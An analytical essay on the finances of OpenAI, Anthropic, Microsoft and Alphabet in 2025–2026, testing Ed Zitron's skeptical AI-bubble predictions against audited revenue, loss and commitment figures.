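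OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue is far higher, at around 70%, according to an analysis of company filings cited in Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Microsoft also doesn't disclose how much profit it makes on these sales, a complaint in Prior (2026), *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*.

Google and Microsoft also own stakes in labs that buy computing power from them, so some of the money they invest comes back as revenue. Suppose Google invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on Google's cloud. At a 36% margin, Google's operating income rises by $3.6 billion. Free cash flow doesn't subtract the investment either, because buying shares isn't capital expenditure. But Google has only got its own $10 billion back, and it has used up $6.4 billion of chips, electricity and staff time. In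 return, it has a stake in the lab, which may turn out to be worth much more than $10 billion or nothing.

Labs matter even more to future revenue. Companies publish a backlog, which is revenue that customers have contracted for but the company hasn't yet earned. Google's rose from $155 billion in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) to $567.7 billion a year later. Microsoft's rose 73% to $677 billion. According to an analysis quoted in *Portents Of Doom*, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about 49% of Microsoft's backlog and 43% of Google's in mid-2026.

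The Microsoft estimate looks about right. OpenAI promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Anthropic has promised to pay at least $44.9 billion by 2033, whether or not it uses the computing power. Those promises total roughly $295 billion, or 44% of Microsoft's backlog, before subtracting what OpenAI has already used.

Google and Microsoft can reply that the contracts are binding. Anthropic must pay however much it uses its chips, and both labs have large and growing revenue from their own customers. Most of the labs' funding has also come from outside Google and Microsoft, so those two companies' investments can't account for all of the labs' spending. And if a lab gave up its capacity during a shortage, another customer might take it. Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, reports strong demand from banks and other businesses as well as from labs, according to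 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026).

But a contract doesn't guarantee that the customer can pay. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $389.9 billion on computing power across all its suppliers. The $81.3 billion from its record share sale would cover about a fifth of that, and the rest has to come from customers or new investors.

Late payments by labs would be an early sign of trouble. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. That 20% rise isn't alarming while sales to OpenAI are growing so quickly. If the debt kept rising after sales stopped growing, Microsoft's shareholders would have good reason to worry, and they could see the change in the next quarterly filing. The backlog would give a later warning, because it usually falls only after a company admits that a customer won't pay in full.

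### Promises and debts

Backlogs count what customers have promised to pay the cloud companies, but the cloud companies have made enormous promises too. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The filing lists $924.4 billion of purchases, such as chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and $130.5 billion of leases on data centers and energy that haven't started yet. It also lists $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. (These add up to $1.15 trillion, so the headline total must count them differently.)

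Most of these purchases have had no effect on Alphabet's profit, because a company doesn't normally record a purchase as a debt until the goods arrive. Much of the money is probably already in Alphabet's planned capital expenditure from 2027, so adding the two would count it twice. The purchases are 1.6 times the size of the backlog, though that comparison is a little unfair because Google Services brings in $96 billion a quarter, mostly from advertisers who don't sign contracts years ahead.

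The guarantees are smaller but in some ways more worrying. If a tenant can't pay for its data center, Alphabet may have to pay instead. The guarantees cost nothing while AI companies are doing well, but they would become expensive in a slump, when Alphabet's own cloud customers would also be cutting back.

Alphabet has started paying for AI with money from investors and lenders. It announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling new shares. In the third quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes and sold another $12.4 billion of shares. Its long-term debt has grown almost sixfold in a year, according to 凤凰网.

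In June, *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) repeated the economist Paul Kedrosky's suggestion that big tech was selling shares because debt was becoming harder to get. Alphabet sold notes over the following three months, which makes this unlikely, at least for Alphabet. It can also afford the interest. If it borrowed another $100 billion at 5%, it would pay $5 billion a year, about 3% of its operating income at the latest quarterly rate. But Alphabet is one of the world's safest borrowers, so we can't infer much from its easy access to credit about the weaker companies that also build data centers.

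Some officials worry more about the whole system than about Alphabet. The news outlet NOTUS obtained a draft US Treasury report that compared parts of the AI market with the dotcom bubble, according to *Portents Of Doom*. The analysts found that AI firms were more entrenched in the US economy than dotcom firms had been. They saw a significant risk to the entire system if, for example, financial conditions changed or AI fell short of its productivity goals.

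The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, gave a similar warning in its 2026 Annual Economic Report. In a passage the same post quotes, it said that AI spending was outpacing the biggest cloud companies' earnings and free cash flow, and that some of them were borrowing as a result. It compared AI to canals in the 1830s and railways in the 1840s, which were useful but attracted more investment than they could repay. It said disappointing returns could lead to a long slump in investment.

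Both warnings show that people who don't sell newsletters share some of the skeptics' concerns, though neither shows that a crash is coming. Borrowing and guarantees also create risks that operating income measures poorly. Interest lowers net income but not operating income, and a guarantee may not affect either until the company expects to pay.

### If OpenAI stopped paying

Imagine that OpenAI had run out of money at the end of June 2026 and bought nothing from Microsoft in the third quarter. The effects on Microsoft's accounts would have arrived at different times:

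| Effect | Where it would appear | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unpaid bills, about $6 billion | Operating income | Within a quarter or so |
| Loss on the stake in OpenAI | Net income | Within a quarter or so |
| Lost sales of up to $10 billion a quarter | Revenue and operating income | Every quarter until other customers took the capacity |
| Canceled contracts, perhaps $200 billion or more | Backlog | The next quarterly report |
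| Chips that nobody wants | Depreciation or a write-down | Perhaps one to three years later |

Microsoft would have saved some money on electricity and other costs. Without those savings, and leaving aside the unpaid bills, its operating income for the quarter would have fallen from $45.9 billion to $35.9 billion, about 5% less than a year earlier. If panic had also cut the price of the rest of Azure by a fifth, operating income would have fallen by about another $4.6 billion, to about $31 billion.

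Alphabet could survive something similar. If Google Cloud's entire profit had disappeared, Alphabet would have made $29.5 billion in the quarter instead of $40.6 billion. Meta would have lost very little directly, since it earns nearly all its money from advertisers. But it would have a harder time than the other two finding another use for its chips, because it has no large cloud business to rent them out.

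A loss on this scale would badly hurt shareholders, especially those who bought when the backlogs were growing fastest. It could also ruin smaller companies that borrowed to build data centers. But Microsoft and Alphabet would still be among the most profitable companies in the world, and they could stop ordering chips once their commitments ran out.

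## Predictions about OpenAI and Anthropic against their accounts

Microsoft can count on OpenAI's $10 billion a quarter only while OpenAI has the money to pay. That depends on whether the skeptics are right about the claim they care about most, that selling AI models can't cover its costs. Their predictions about the labs' revenue have failed badly, but those about profit have held up fairly well.

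In July 2024, Zitron wrote that a "race to the bottom" would "significantly hamper OpenAI's ability to expand revenue". Rival labs were training similar models on similar data, and he was confident that somebody would soon sell a model as powerful as OpenAI's cheapest one for less. He also saw "no path to profitability". Marcus made much the same forecast in November 2024, writing that price wars would "keep revenue low" and profits would be elusive.

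Zitron's most specific criticism was of OpenAI's own forecast. In the fall of 2024, the company expected revenue of $3.7 billion that year, $11.6 billion in 2025 and $100 billion by 2029. Zitron called this "so egregious that I am surprised it's not some kind of financial crime". He thought OpenAI's growth was already slowing and would "slow dramatically" in the new year. He estimated that OpenAI would need about 18 million more ChatGPT subscribers to meet its 2025 forecast, and he didn't think it could find them.

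### What the labs sold

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, 13% above the forecast Zitron had mocked and about three and a half times its 2024 revenue.

OpenAI gives Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and its accounts count sales before Microsoft takes that share, according to Where's Your Ed At. Without Microsoft's share, the 2025 figure would be about $10.5 billion, which is below the target. But the target almost certainly includes that share too, because OpenAI's forecast and accounts for 2024 both show $3.7 billion.

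Growth continued in 2026. The table gives each lab's actual revenue by quarter, in billions of dollars:

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Third quarter of 2025 | about 3.4 | 1.4 |
| First quarter of 2026 | about 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | 17.0 |

OpenAI's two latest figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and its two earlier ones are estimates based on the growth rates in the same article. Most of Anthropic's figures come from its IPO filings, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its revenue for the first quarter of 2026 comes from investor documents described by Fortune (2026).

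The two columns aren't quite comparable because Anthropic counts all the money from sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Anthropic's lead is therefore probably smaller than $7 billion a quarter, but the difference in counting can't explain the twelvefold rise in Anthropic's own revenue in a year.

Results from early 2026 slightly support Zitron. OpenAI grew by only 18% in the second quarter, and Anthropic overtook it. OpenAI evidently lost some sales to competition, but the customers who went to Anthropic, largely for its coding tools, were still paying for a generative AI model. The industry therefore had a very good quarter even though OpenAI had a bad one.

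OpenAI now has a decent chance of meeting the rest of the forecast. If it takes in about $35 billion in 2026, its revenue will need to grow by a little over 40% a year to reach $100 billion in 2029. That would be hard for a company of its size, but it is much slower than its growth so far.

### The price war happened

Zitron and Marcus were right that the labs would cut prices. OpenAI said in October 2024 that it had lowered the price of its API, which other companies use to build its models into their products, by 99% in two years. After a 99% cut, customers have to buy 100 times as much to produce the same revenue.

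More recent price cuts, through new model prices and contract discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan's report on the company's filing. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used so much more. With the same usage and no price cuts, it would have risen by about $6 billion, so the price war reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by roughly a tenth. That estimate may be too high, since some customers presumably bought more because prices fell.

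Cheaper models seem to have helped OpenAI. According to Dina, Bloomberg credited the company's third-quarter recovery to "aggressive price cuts", new models and a bigger push into AI agents.

The skeptics' mistake was underestimating demand. In October 2024, Zitron noted that OpenAI made only about $1 billion a year from its API. He took this as a sign that businesses didn't want the technology, and suggested that companies building generative AI into their products might not spend even $10 billion a year on it in total. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI's president now says most of the company's revenue comes from business customers.

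The prediction was a reasonable inference from 2024 sales figures if the models stayed as they were, and Zitron thought they would. Once models could do several hours of a programmer's work, businesses had a reason to buy far more access to them, and falling prices made that easier.

### Run rates and real revenue

News reports often give the labs' revenue as a run rate, which scales revenue from a recent month or quarter up to a full year. OpenAI adds up its revenue for four weeks and multiplies by 13, according to a report in The Information that Where's Your Ed At quotes.

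Annualized revenue projects a short period of sales over a full year, so for a company growing as fast as OpenAI, it is far above what the company has earned. OpenAI said its annualized revenue reached $20 billion in 2025, according to Gizmodo, but it took in $13.07 billion during the year. Both figures can be true, because four weeks of sales worth about $1.5 billion would give annualized revenue of $20 billion even if sales had been much lower in the spring.

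The same gap exists in 2026. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with a run rate of about $50 billion, which implies sales of roughly $3.8 billion every four weeks. Over the whole quarter, it averaged about $3.1 billion every four weeks. Testing a forecast for calendar 2026 requires waiting for the full year's revenue, which will not match the $50 billion run rate.

Landymore reports that the $50 billion figure was $20 billion short of what OpenAI had told investors a month earlier. But judging by The Next Web's earlier coverage, which Dina links to, the $70 billion seems to have been a forecast for the end of the year. If so, the figures don't conflict, and OpenAI has until the end of December to reach $70 billion.

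### Where the audited figures came from

The best figures for OpenAI's finances in 2024 and 2025 come from Zitron himself. In June 2026 he published numbers from audited financial documents he had seen. The full figures are in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

The *Financial Times* then checked them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) says the newspaper cited numbers from "an independent journalist" that people familiar with the matter had confirmed. Many other outlets credited only the newspaper, which Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* rightly called shameful. Fortune (2026) named both the journalist and the newspaper. Two news stories that give the same 2025 loss are therefore usually repeating one set of documents and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

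The scoop also refuted some of Zitron's earlier claims. In November 2025, Zitron, in *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, doubted Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI's revenue for the year would be well above $13 billion. He estimated that the company had made around $8 billion by the end of September. In April 2026 he called even $13 billion "very unlikely", because it would have required $8 billion in a single quarter. By his own November estimate, it would have required only about $5 billion. Two months later, his documents put the total at $13.07 billion. (Altman's "well more" than $13 billion doesn't look good either.)

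Zitron reported in a headline that OpenAI's losses had risen nearly eightfold, from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion. Those are net losses after some unusual adjustments. The 2025 figure includes a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' rights to convert their money into shares and similar claims, and leaves out $21.8 billion of losses assigned to other owners in the accounts. OpenAI's operating loss, which is a better guide to the business, rose about 2.4-fold, from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion, while its revenue rose 3.5-fold.

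### What it costs to sell a dollar of AI

The documents also break down OpenAI's costs. The last two columns show each cost per dollar of revenue.

| | 2024 ($ billions) | 2025 ($ billions) | Per $1 of revenue, 2024 | Per $1 of revenue, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cost of revenue (mainly running the models) | 2.65 | 7.50 | $0.72 | $0.57 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | $2.11 | $1.47 |
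| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | $0.30 | $0.44 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | $0.25 | $0.12 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | $2.37 | $1.60 |

Zitron correctly predicted that OpenAI wouldn't become profitable by tripling its revenue, though he slightly underestimated its costs. In October 2024 he estimated that OpenAI spent $2.35 to make $1, so reaching $11.6 billion of revenue would cost more than $27 billion. OpenAI's revenue exceeded $11.6 billion, and it spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue.

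Ed Zitron was wrong about why OpenAI loses money. He wrote that OpenAI "loses money every single time that somebody uses their product", which would mean that every new customer increases the loss. But in 2025 OpenAI spent 57 cents to deliver each dollar of sales. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* argues that this removes the central support for his theory, since OpenAI earns far more from ChatGPT than it spends to serve it.

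That is probably a slight overstatement. OpenAI could have booked part of the cost of serving free users as marketing, since free use attracts paying customers. If its entire marketing budget had gone on free users, which can't be right, serving everybody would have cost $13.23 billion, slightly more than revenue. The documents suggest that the real amount was much smaller, because only $527 million of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its largest known supplier of computing power that year, counted as sales and marketing. OpenAI almost certainly made money serving its models, though perhaps less than 43 cents per dollar of revenue.

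OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion in 2025 even without its $19.18 billion of research and development spending, because marketing and administration cost more than the margin on its sales. It is therefore a counterexample to the argument, sometimes made to skeptics, that the labs would be profitable if they stopped doing research.

In the latest figures, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. Revenue grew by $3.3 billion between the two quarters, while costs grew by about $4.1 billion. Adjusted figures usually leave out costs such as pay in the form of shares, so these losses aren't directly comparable with the audited ones.

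Advertising has made little difference to OpenAI's losses so far. Meta and Google make most of their money from free users by showing them ads, and Zitron argued in 2024 that OpenAI had no equivalent. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, though Altman had once described them as a last resort. By August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, Landymore reports. A full year at that rate would cover about eight days of the company's third-quarter losses.

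### GPT-5 and the cost of staying ahead

The research group Epoch AI compared OpenAI's revenue from one model, GPT-5, with the costs of developing and serving it over the whole period before its replacement. OpenAI made money serving GPT-5, but not enough in that time to cover the cost of developing it, as The Argument reports.

A product can be profitable every month and still lose money overall. In an invented example, a lab spends $6 billion developing a model. Customers pay $2 billion a month for it and serving them costs $1 billion, so the lab would recover the development cost in six months. But a rival releases something better, the lab has to replace its model after four months, and it loses $2 billion overall.

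If sales were 50% higher at the same margin, the model would earn $1.5 billion a month and repay the $6 billion in four months. But if the lab used those higher sales to justify a $9 billion successor, that model would be $3 billion short after four months. As long as development costs rise as fast as sales, growth alone won't bring a profit.

This is a more serious argument against the labs than the claim that they lose money on every answer. It also supports Marcus's point about moats, since a lab with a lasting advantage could keep each model on sale for longer. The result is tentative, though. Some of the research behind GPT-5 presumably helped OpenAI build later models, so charging all of it to GPT-5 makes the model look worse than it was. The study also covers only one model from one lab, when that lab's revenue was about a third of what it is now.

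The Argument says the race could easily bankrupt the loser. With one fewer rival, the winner could then replace its models less often and cut prices less sharply, unless Google or a free model kept up the pressure. One lab's failure could therefore make another profitable, so the first bankruptcy would not necessarily mean the end of the industry.

### Anthropic's one profitable quarter

Anthropic, a leading AI lab, covered its costs in the second quarter of 2026, including what it spent on research. It made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. In the third quarter it was unprofitable again, with an operating loss of $567 million.

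That loss includes $2 billion of charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. The charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Excluding them is fair when judging whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of the models, though employees might reasonably see the program as part of their pay.

The more worrying cost is computing power. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on capacity it had bought on short contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity on long ones. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charges and pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15% even though it was selling much more. The skeptics would expect that, but the company still made a profit on this measure.

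Anthropic's net loss was far bigger, at $23.3 billion for the quarter. Most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. This kind of charge grows as the company's value rises. Suppose an investor lends a startup $100 and can swap the loan for 1% of the company. If the company's value rises from $10,000 to $20,000, that 1% is worth $200, and the startup has to record a $100 loss even though it has paid out no money.

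*Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that these charges made up $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss over the first nine months of 2026. Most of the loss came from the rise in Anthropic's price, and a crash in that price would have produced a gain, so the $104 billion doesn't prove that selling AI can't be profitable.

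The prediction that profits would be elusive was mostly right, though vague. Two years later, the two largest labs have had one quarter of operating profit between them. Marcus expected price wars to prevent profits by keeping revenue low, but OpenAI loses money because it spends more on research than it takes in from customers. It could in principle cut that spending, though it would probably lose customers to its rivals.

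Zitron's stronger claim, that OpenAI has no path to profitability, will take years to test. Smith (2025) describes financial documents in which OpenAI expected to lose about $74 billion from operations in 2028 and become profitable by 2030. Another $20 billion loss in 2027 would therefore be almost no evidence for either side, but a loss of that size in 2030 would be strong evidence for Zitron.

### A $30 billion industry?

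Pixel Envy quotes Zitron's estimate that language models are really a $30 billion-a-year industry. OpenAI and Anthropic took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. Zitron would have to dismiss 72% of that revenue to get down to $30 billion.

Some of the labs' revenue does depend on investors. Many AI startups buy models with venture capital, and would buy less if that funding dried up. The labs also sell to companies that own shares in them. Zitron's documents give a rough idea of the size of those sales at OpenAI. In 2025 it received $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft, both major investors, which together made up 9% of its revenue. For the share to reach 72%, other customers spending investors' money would have to account for another 63% of revenue.

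He may mean something else, such as the revenue that would remain if the labs charged enough to make a profit. Higher prices would drive some customers away. But Anthropic's 15% adjusted margin suggests that it could cover its ordinary costs at close to its current prices, and it has more than half of the two labs' combined revenue.

### Character.AI

Character.AI, which Zitron had said was likely to fail early, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. In early December, the company said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval.

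This counts in Zitron's favor, but it's weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. Character.AI had lost its founders and much of its research team to Google two years earlier. It also faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, which would threaten a company in any industry. In the same year, SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, another AI company whose prospects Zitron had dismissed. Failed AI companies will always be easy to find, because most startups fail even in good times.

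### How long the money lasts

Investors have given OpenAI far more money than Zitron thought they would. In July 2024 he guessed that OpenAI needed $20 billion over the next two years "to even stay in the game", and another $20 billion to get any further. It raised about $169 billion in that time. In October 2024 he correctly predicted that OpenAI would need another round by July 2025 at least as big as its $6.6 billion one, and the next round was six times as large.

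We roughly estimate that OpenAI's money would last until about spring 2029 at its current rate of loss. If its losses rose toward the $74 billion it projected for 2028, the money would run out in 2028. OpenAI had about $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025 and then agreed to the $122 billion round. We assume that the whole round arrived in cash, that operating losses approximate the cash OpenAI spends, and that its loss in the first quarter was about the same as in the second. On those assumptions, it would have had roughly $115 billion left at the end of September 2026.

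This makes a collapse before mid-2027 look unlikely unless some of the promised money fails to arrive or spending jumps. It also means OpenAI will probably have to raise more money from investors within two years. In June it filed confidentially for its own share sale, which would be a second test of Zitron's claim that going public would be nearly impossible.

Anthropic has more time but has made larger commitments. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line, and raised another $81.3 billion in November. It has to spend $70 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments within twelve months, which it can easily afford. The total covers leases as well as purchases, which is probably why it is so much more than the $389.9 billion minimum for computing power. It does not include another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments for computing,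 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic is signing these long contracts partly to replace the expensive short-term capacity that pushed it into a loss. This should improve its margins while demand is growing, but it also makes a slowdown much more dangerous, because a lab has to keep paying for a long contract after it could have let a short one expire.

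Whether Anthropic can pay therefore depends on how fast its growth slows. Its revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, so the growth rate fell by about two thirds. If the growth rate kept falling by two thirds every quarter, revenue would level off at around $21 billion a quarter, or $84 billion a year, and Anthropic's commitments would equal more than ten years of its entire revenue. If revenue instead grew by 10% a quarter for the next three years, it would reach about $53 billion a quarter, and the commitments would equal a little over four years of revenue.

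## When a forecaster's numbers do not support the argument

Zitron called a revenue figure for OpenAI "very unlikely" two months before he published the audited accounts that confirmed it. He works hard to find numbers, which is a large part of his appeal. Luu noticed that people cite him as someone who has looked at the figures, which makes their own claims seem better supported. But an article can contain many accurate figures and still reach a conclusion they don't support.

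Four questions help to check an argument like this:

1. Is the number right?
2. Does it measure what the author claims?
3. Does the conclusion follow from it?
4. Does it fit the author's other claims?

Checking a number first saves work, because there is little point in arguing about what it implies if it is wrong. But nobody can check everything in a newsletter that often runs past 10,000 words. Luu estimated that refuting the first 90 seconds of one of Zitron's talks would take 30 to 60 minutes, even with all the facts at hand, and Zitron's fans could then reply that Luu hadn't addressed some other point. It's better to start with the figures that the conclusion depends on, because an error in any other figure hardly matters.

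### Is the number right?

On March 9, 2026, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a federal court in a sworn statement that the company's revenue had exceeded $5 billion "to date". Zitron, in *The Beginning Of History*, compared this with the run rates that Anthropic had announced or leaked since the start of 2025. He divided each run rate by 12 to get monthly revenue, estimated the periods in between, and got a total of $3.642 billion for 2025. News outlets had reported $4.5 billion, and he wrote that there wasn't "a chance in Hell" that this was true.

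The method was sensible. Zitron had used it the previous summer to estimate that Anthropic had revenue of about $1.5 billion through July 2025 (daily.dev, *How Much Money Do OpenAI And Anthropic Actually Make?*). The company's prospectus later put its revenue for the first half of that year at $1.2 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Adding a month at July's run rate gives nearly $1.6 billion, which is close to his estimate.

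The mistake in March was in the arithmetic. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, went through Zitron's spreadsheet and found that it counted some days twice and left others out. (Another reader noticed that it contained a February 30.) Luu quotes Lee's list of errors. This table estimates what each one was worth, using the run rates of the time:

| | $ billions |
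|---|---:|
| Zitron's total for 2025 | 3.64 |
| Add February 1–10, which he left out | +0.03 |
| Remove the second count of March 1–10 | −0.04 |
| Add a month, because he counted August 21 to October 21 as one month | +0.58 |
| Add October 21 to November 1, which he left out | +0.21 |
| Corrected total | 4.42 |
| Revenue in Anthropic's prospectus | 4.59 |

The errors in February and March nearly cancel out. The errors in the fall matter far more, because Anthropic was earning several times as much by then. Valuing the missing month at August's lower run rate would lower the corrected total to about $4.3 billion. The actual figure, $4.585 billion, comes from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research profile that cites the prospectus.

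*Where's Ed*, a flyingpenguin blog post that took Zitron's side, lists the run rates with their dates. A cruder check is to draw straight lines between them and add up the year, which also gives about $4.3 billion. In March 2026, this would have been enough to show that $4.5 billion was plausible.

Zitron was also puzzled that his total for Anthropic's revenue from January 2025 to early March 2026, $6.66 billion, was far more than the $5 billion in Rao's statement. (The amounts he printed add up to only about $6.05 billion.) Putting the missing days back raises his total here too, which slightly widens the gap. On Hacker News, windexh8er argued that a finance chief with $6.7 billion of revenue would have sworn to more than $6 billion. That was a reasonable expectation, and the words "to date" were easy to misunderstand.

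The explanation was that the $5 billion included revenue only through the end of 2025. Reuters attributed this to a person familiar with the matter, in a passage quoted in a thread started by latinodev. The later accounts are consistent with it. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, which implies about $0.4 billion in 2024. Revenue for the two years adds up to almost exactly $5 billion, and 2023 would add a little more.

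Zitron had considered that the statement might leave out the most recent revenue, but he said the numbers still wouldn't match. That was true of his $3.6 billion total for 2025, which contained an arithmetic mistake. The corrected total nearly matches, so the mistake had made the simplest explanation look wrong.

He also thought it unlikely that Anthropic had made 23% of its lifetime revenue in a single month. But the company earned more revenue in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025.

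Zitron deserves credit for linking to his figures, which let Lee find the errors. But Zitron kept his conclusion for too long. He repeated it a week later, and in May he wrote in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, on Where's Your Ed At, that the $4.5 billion was still "difficult to match" with Rao's statement.

### Does it measure what the author claims?

Zitron cited a fall in Facebook's monthly users in the talk where he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu thinks this figure came from Similarweb's estimates of website traffic. Meta had stopped publishing a monthly count for Facebook in December 2023, but Luu says most other estimates were rising and that the figures Meta did publish generally showed growing use.

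Website visits can fall while the number of users grows. Suppose 100 people use Facebook, 60 in a web browser and 40 on a phone app. If 30 of the browser users switch to the app and 10 new people join on their phones, the website has half as many visitors, but Facebook has 10% more users.

In Luu's experience, outside traffic estimates give little more than a rough order of magnitude. That may be slightly too harsh, since an estimate that is always 20% too low still gives the right trend. But people were moving from browsers to apps during these years, so website counts probably missed a growing share of users, which can look like a decline in use.

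Meta's own figures don't show whether Facebook is losing users either, because its daily count combines all its apps. Facebook could be losing people while WhatsApp gains them. Meta also has an incentive to report a high count. But Zitron said the whole company was dying, and the combined count is better evidence for judging that claim. The best evidence is revenue, and Meta's was growing by more than a fifth a year.

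### Does the conclusion follow?

Zitron gives a detailed account of how Google search got worse. He says the executive Prabhakar Raghavan took over search in 2020 from Ben Gomes, who had defended it, and put business metrics ahead of good results. Luu doubts that one man was responsible, because people at Google had been fighting over this for years.

Even if every part of the story is true, making search worse to raise revenue would give Google less reason to be desperate. Luu points out that even if users eventually leave in disgust, a future decline can't explain desperation in 2024. Google could also have grown through YouTube and its cloud business.

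Zitron's argument about subscriptions has a similar gap. In *Why Are We Still Doing This?*, he reported that someone paying $20 a month for Claude could use as much as $163 of computing, at the prices Anthropic charges customers who pay by use. He estimated that providing this would cost Anthropic $101, and concluded that subscriptions were "horrendously unprofitable".

This is the cost of a subscriber who uses as much as possible. If a light user costs $5 to serve, Anthropic makes $15 on each light user and loses $81 on each heavy one, so it makes money as long as fewer than about 16% of its subscribers are heavy users. Zitron didn't know what share were heavy users, but wrote that he imagined "a lot of users" were testing the limits.

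Kelsey Piper, who critiqued Zitron in The Argument in April 2026, found the same reasoning in his writing about OpenAI. Zitron had found users of OpenAI's coding tool who used $1,000 to $2,000 of computing in a week on a $200-a-month plan, and he declared, "This isn't a real business." Piper compared the plan to an all-you-can-eat restaurant, which can lose money on its hungriest customers and still make a profit.

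According to Anthropic's documentation, developers using Claude averaged about $6 of computing a day, and 90% of them stayed below $12. Zitron dismissed $6 as "a silly number for anybody coding" and cited people on Reddit, including one who reported spending $200 to $300 a day. Anthropic's average may have been too low or out of date, but people who post about enormous bills are unlikely to be typical, so their reports are a poor substitute for an average.

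He also doubted that customers would accept usage-based pricing, because they couldn't predict their bills. Sacra reports that usage-based payments made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Subscriptions, which may still lose money, made up the other 21%.

In the same article, Zitron imagined a firm with 100 engineers who each use $40 of AI a day, and warned that the firm would be spending more than 10% of its salary bill on computing. He counted 365 days a year, but with about 230 working days, the annual cost is $920,000, or 7% of the $12.5 million salary bill. Both percentages measure only the cost of AI, and whether it is worth paying depends on how much more the engineers get done. A 20% increase would easily justify the spending, but a 2% increase would not.

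### Does it fit the author's other claims?

Piper noticed that Zitron often argues against AI by saying that companies are building far too many data centers and that demand won't grow fast enough to pay for them. He also counts it against AI that many of these data centers are late or will never open. But if companies are planning too much capacity, delays and cancellations should reduce the damage. Piper joked that someone could defend a theory in which local opponents of data centers saved the AI companies from their own mistake.

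Both claims can be true if they are about different companies. Zitron wrote that Nebius, a company that rents out computing power, had signed huge contracts with Microsoft and Meta while it had only about 170 megawatts of active power. If Nebius missed its deadlines, Microsoft could cancel its contract, which would hurt Nebius and its lenders but save Microsoft from paying for capacity it might not need. A careful forecaster would therefore specify who loses money in each case and predict trouble for the builders before their customers.

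Zitron's forecast about Gemini also conflicted with his view that Google was desperate enough to force AI into everything, since such a company could easily have reached its target. Luu went further and argued that the 750 million users Gemini reached proved both claims wrong, because a desperate Google would have passed a billion. That argument fails, since user numbers can rise because people like a product or because its owner puts it in front of them everywhere. Gemini passed 1 billion users in August 2026, according to Sacra, but that doesn't show that Google had become desperate in the meantime.

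If two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. In *The Beginning Of History*, for example, Zitron wrote that Anthropic's "deception was intentional" and, shortly afterwards, "I am not stating that it is lying." Readers can't tell how strong an accusation he meant to make, so it's hard to know what would refute it.

### From weak demand to suspected fraud

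Piper compared Zitron's articles from 2024 with those from 2026. In 2024, he quoted companies that admitted AI had added nothing to their revenue. He argued that AI would have to get much better before it could pay for itself, and that it wouldn't. Piper thought at the time that Zitron might be right about the bubble. But the models improved, prices fell and companies started paying for them.

By 2026, Zitron was suggesting that the labs' revenue figures were false. He compared OpenAI to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed amid fraud. He wrote that he had no proof but would bet that OpenAI counted free usage as revenue. He also questioned how Anthropic's monthly revenue could have risen from $700 million in December 2025 to about $2.4 billion in April 2026. Piper took this shift as more or less a confession that Zitron's economic case no longer worked.

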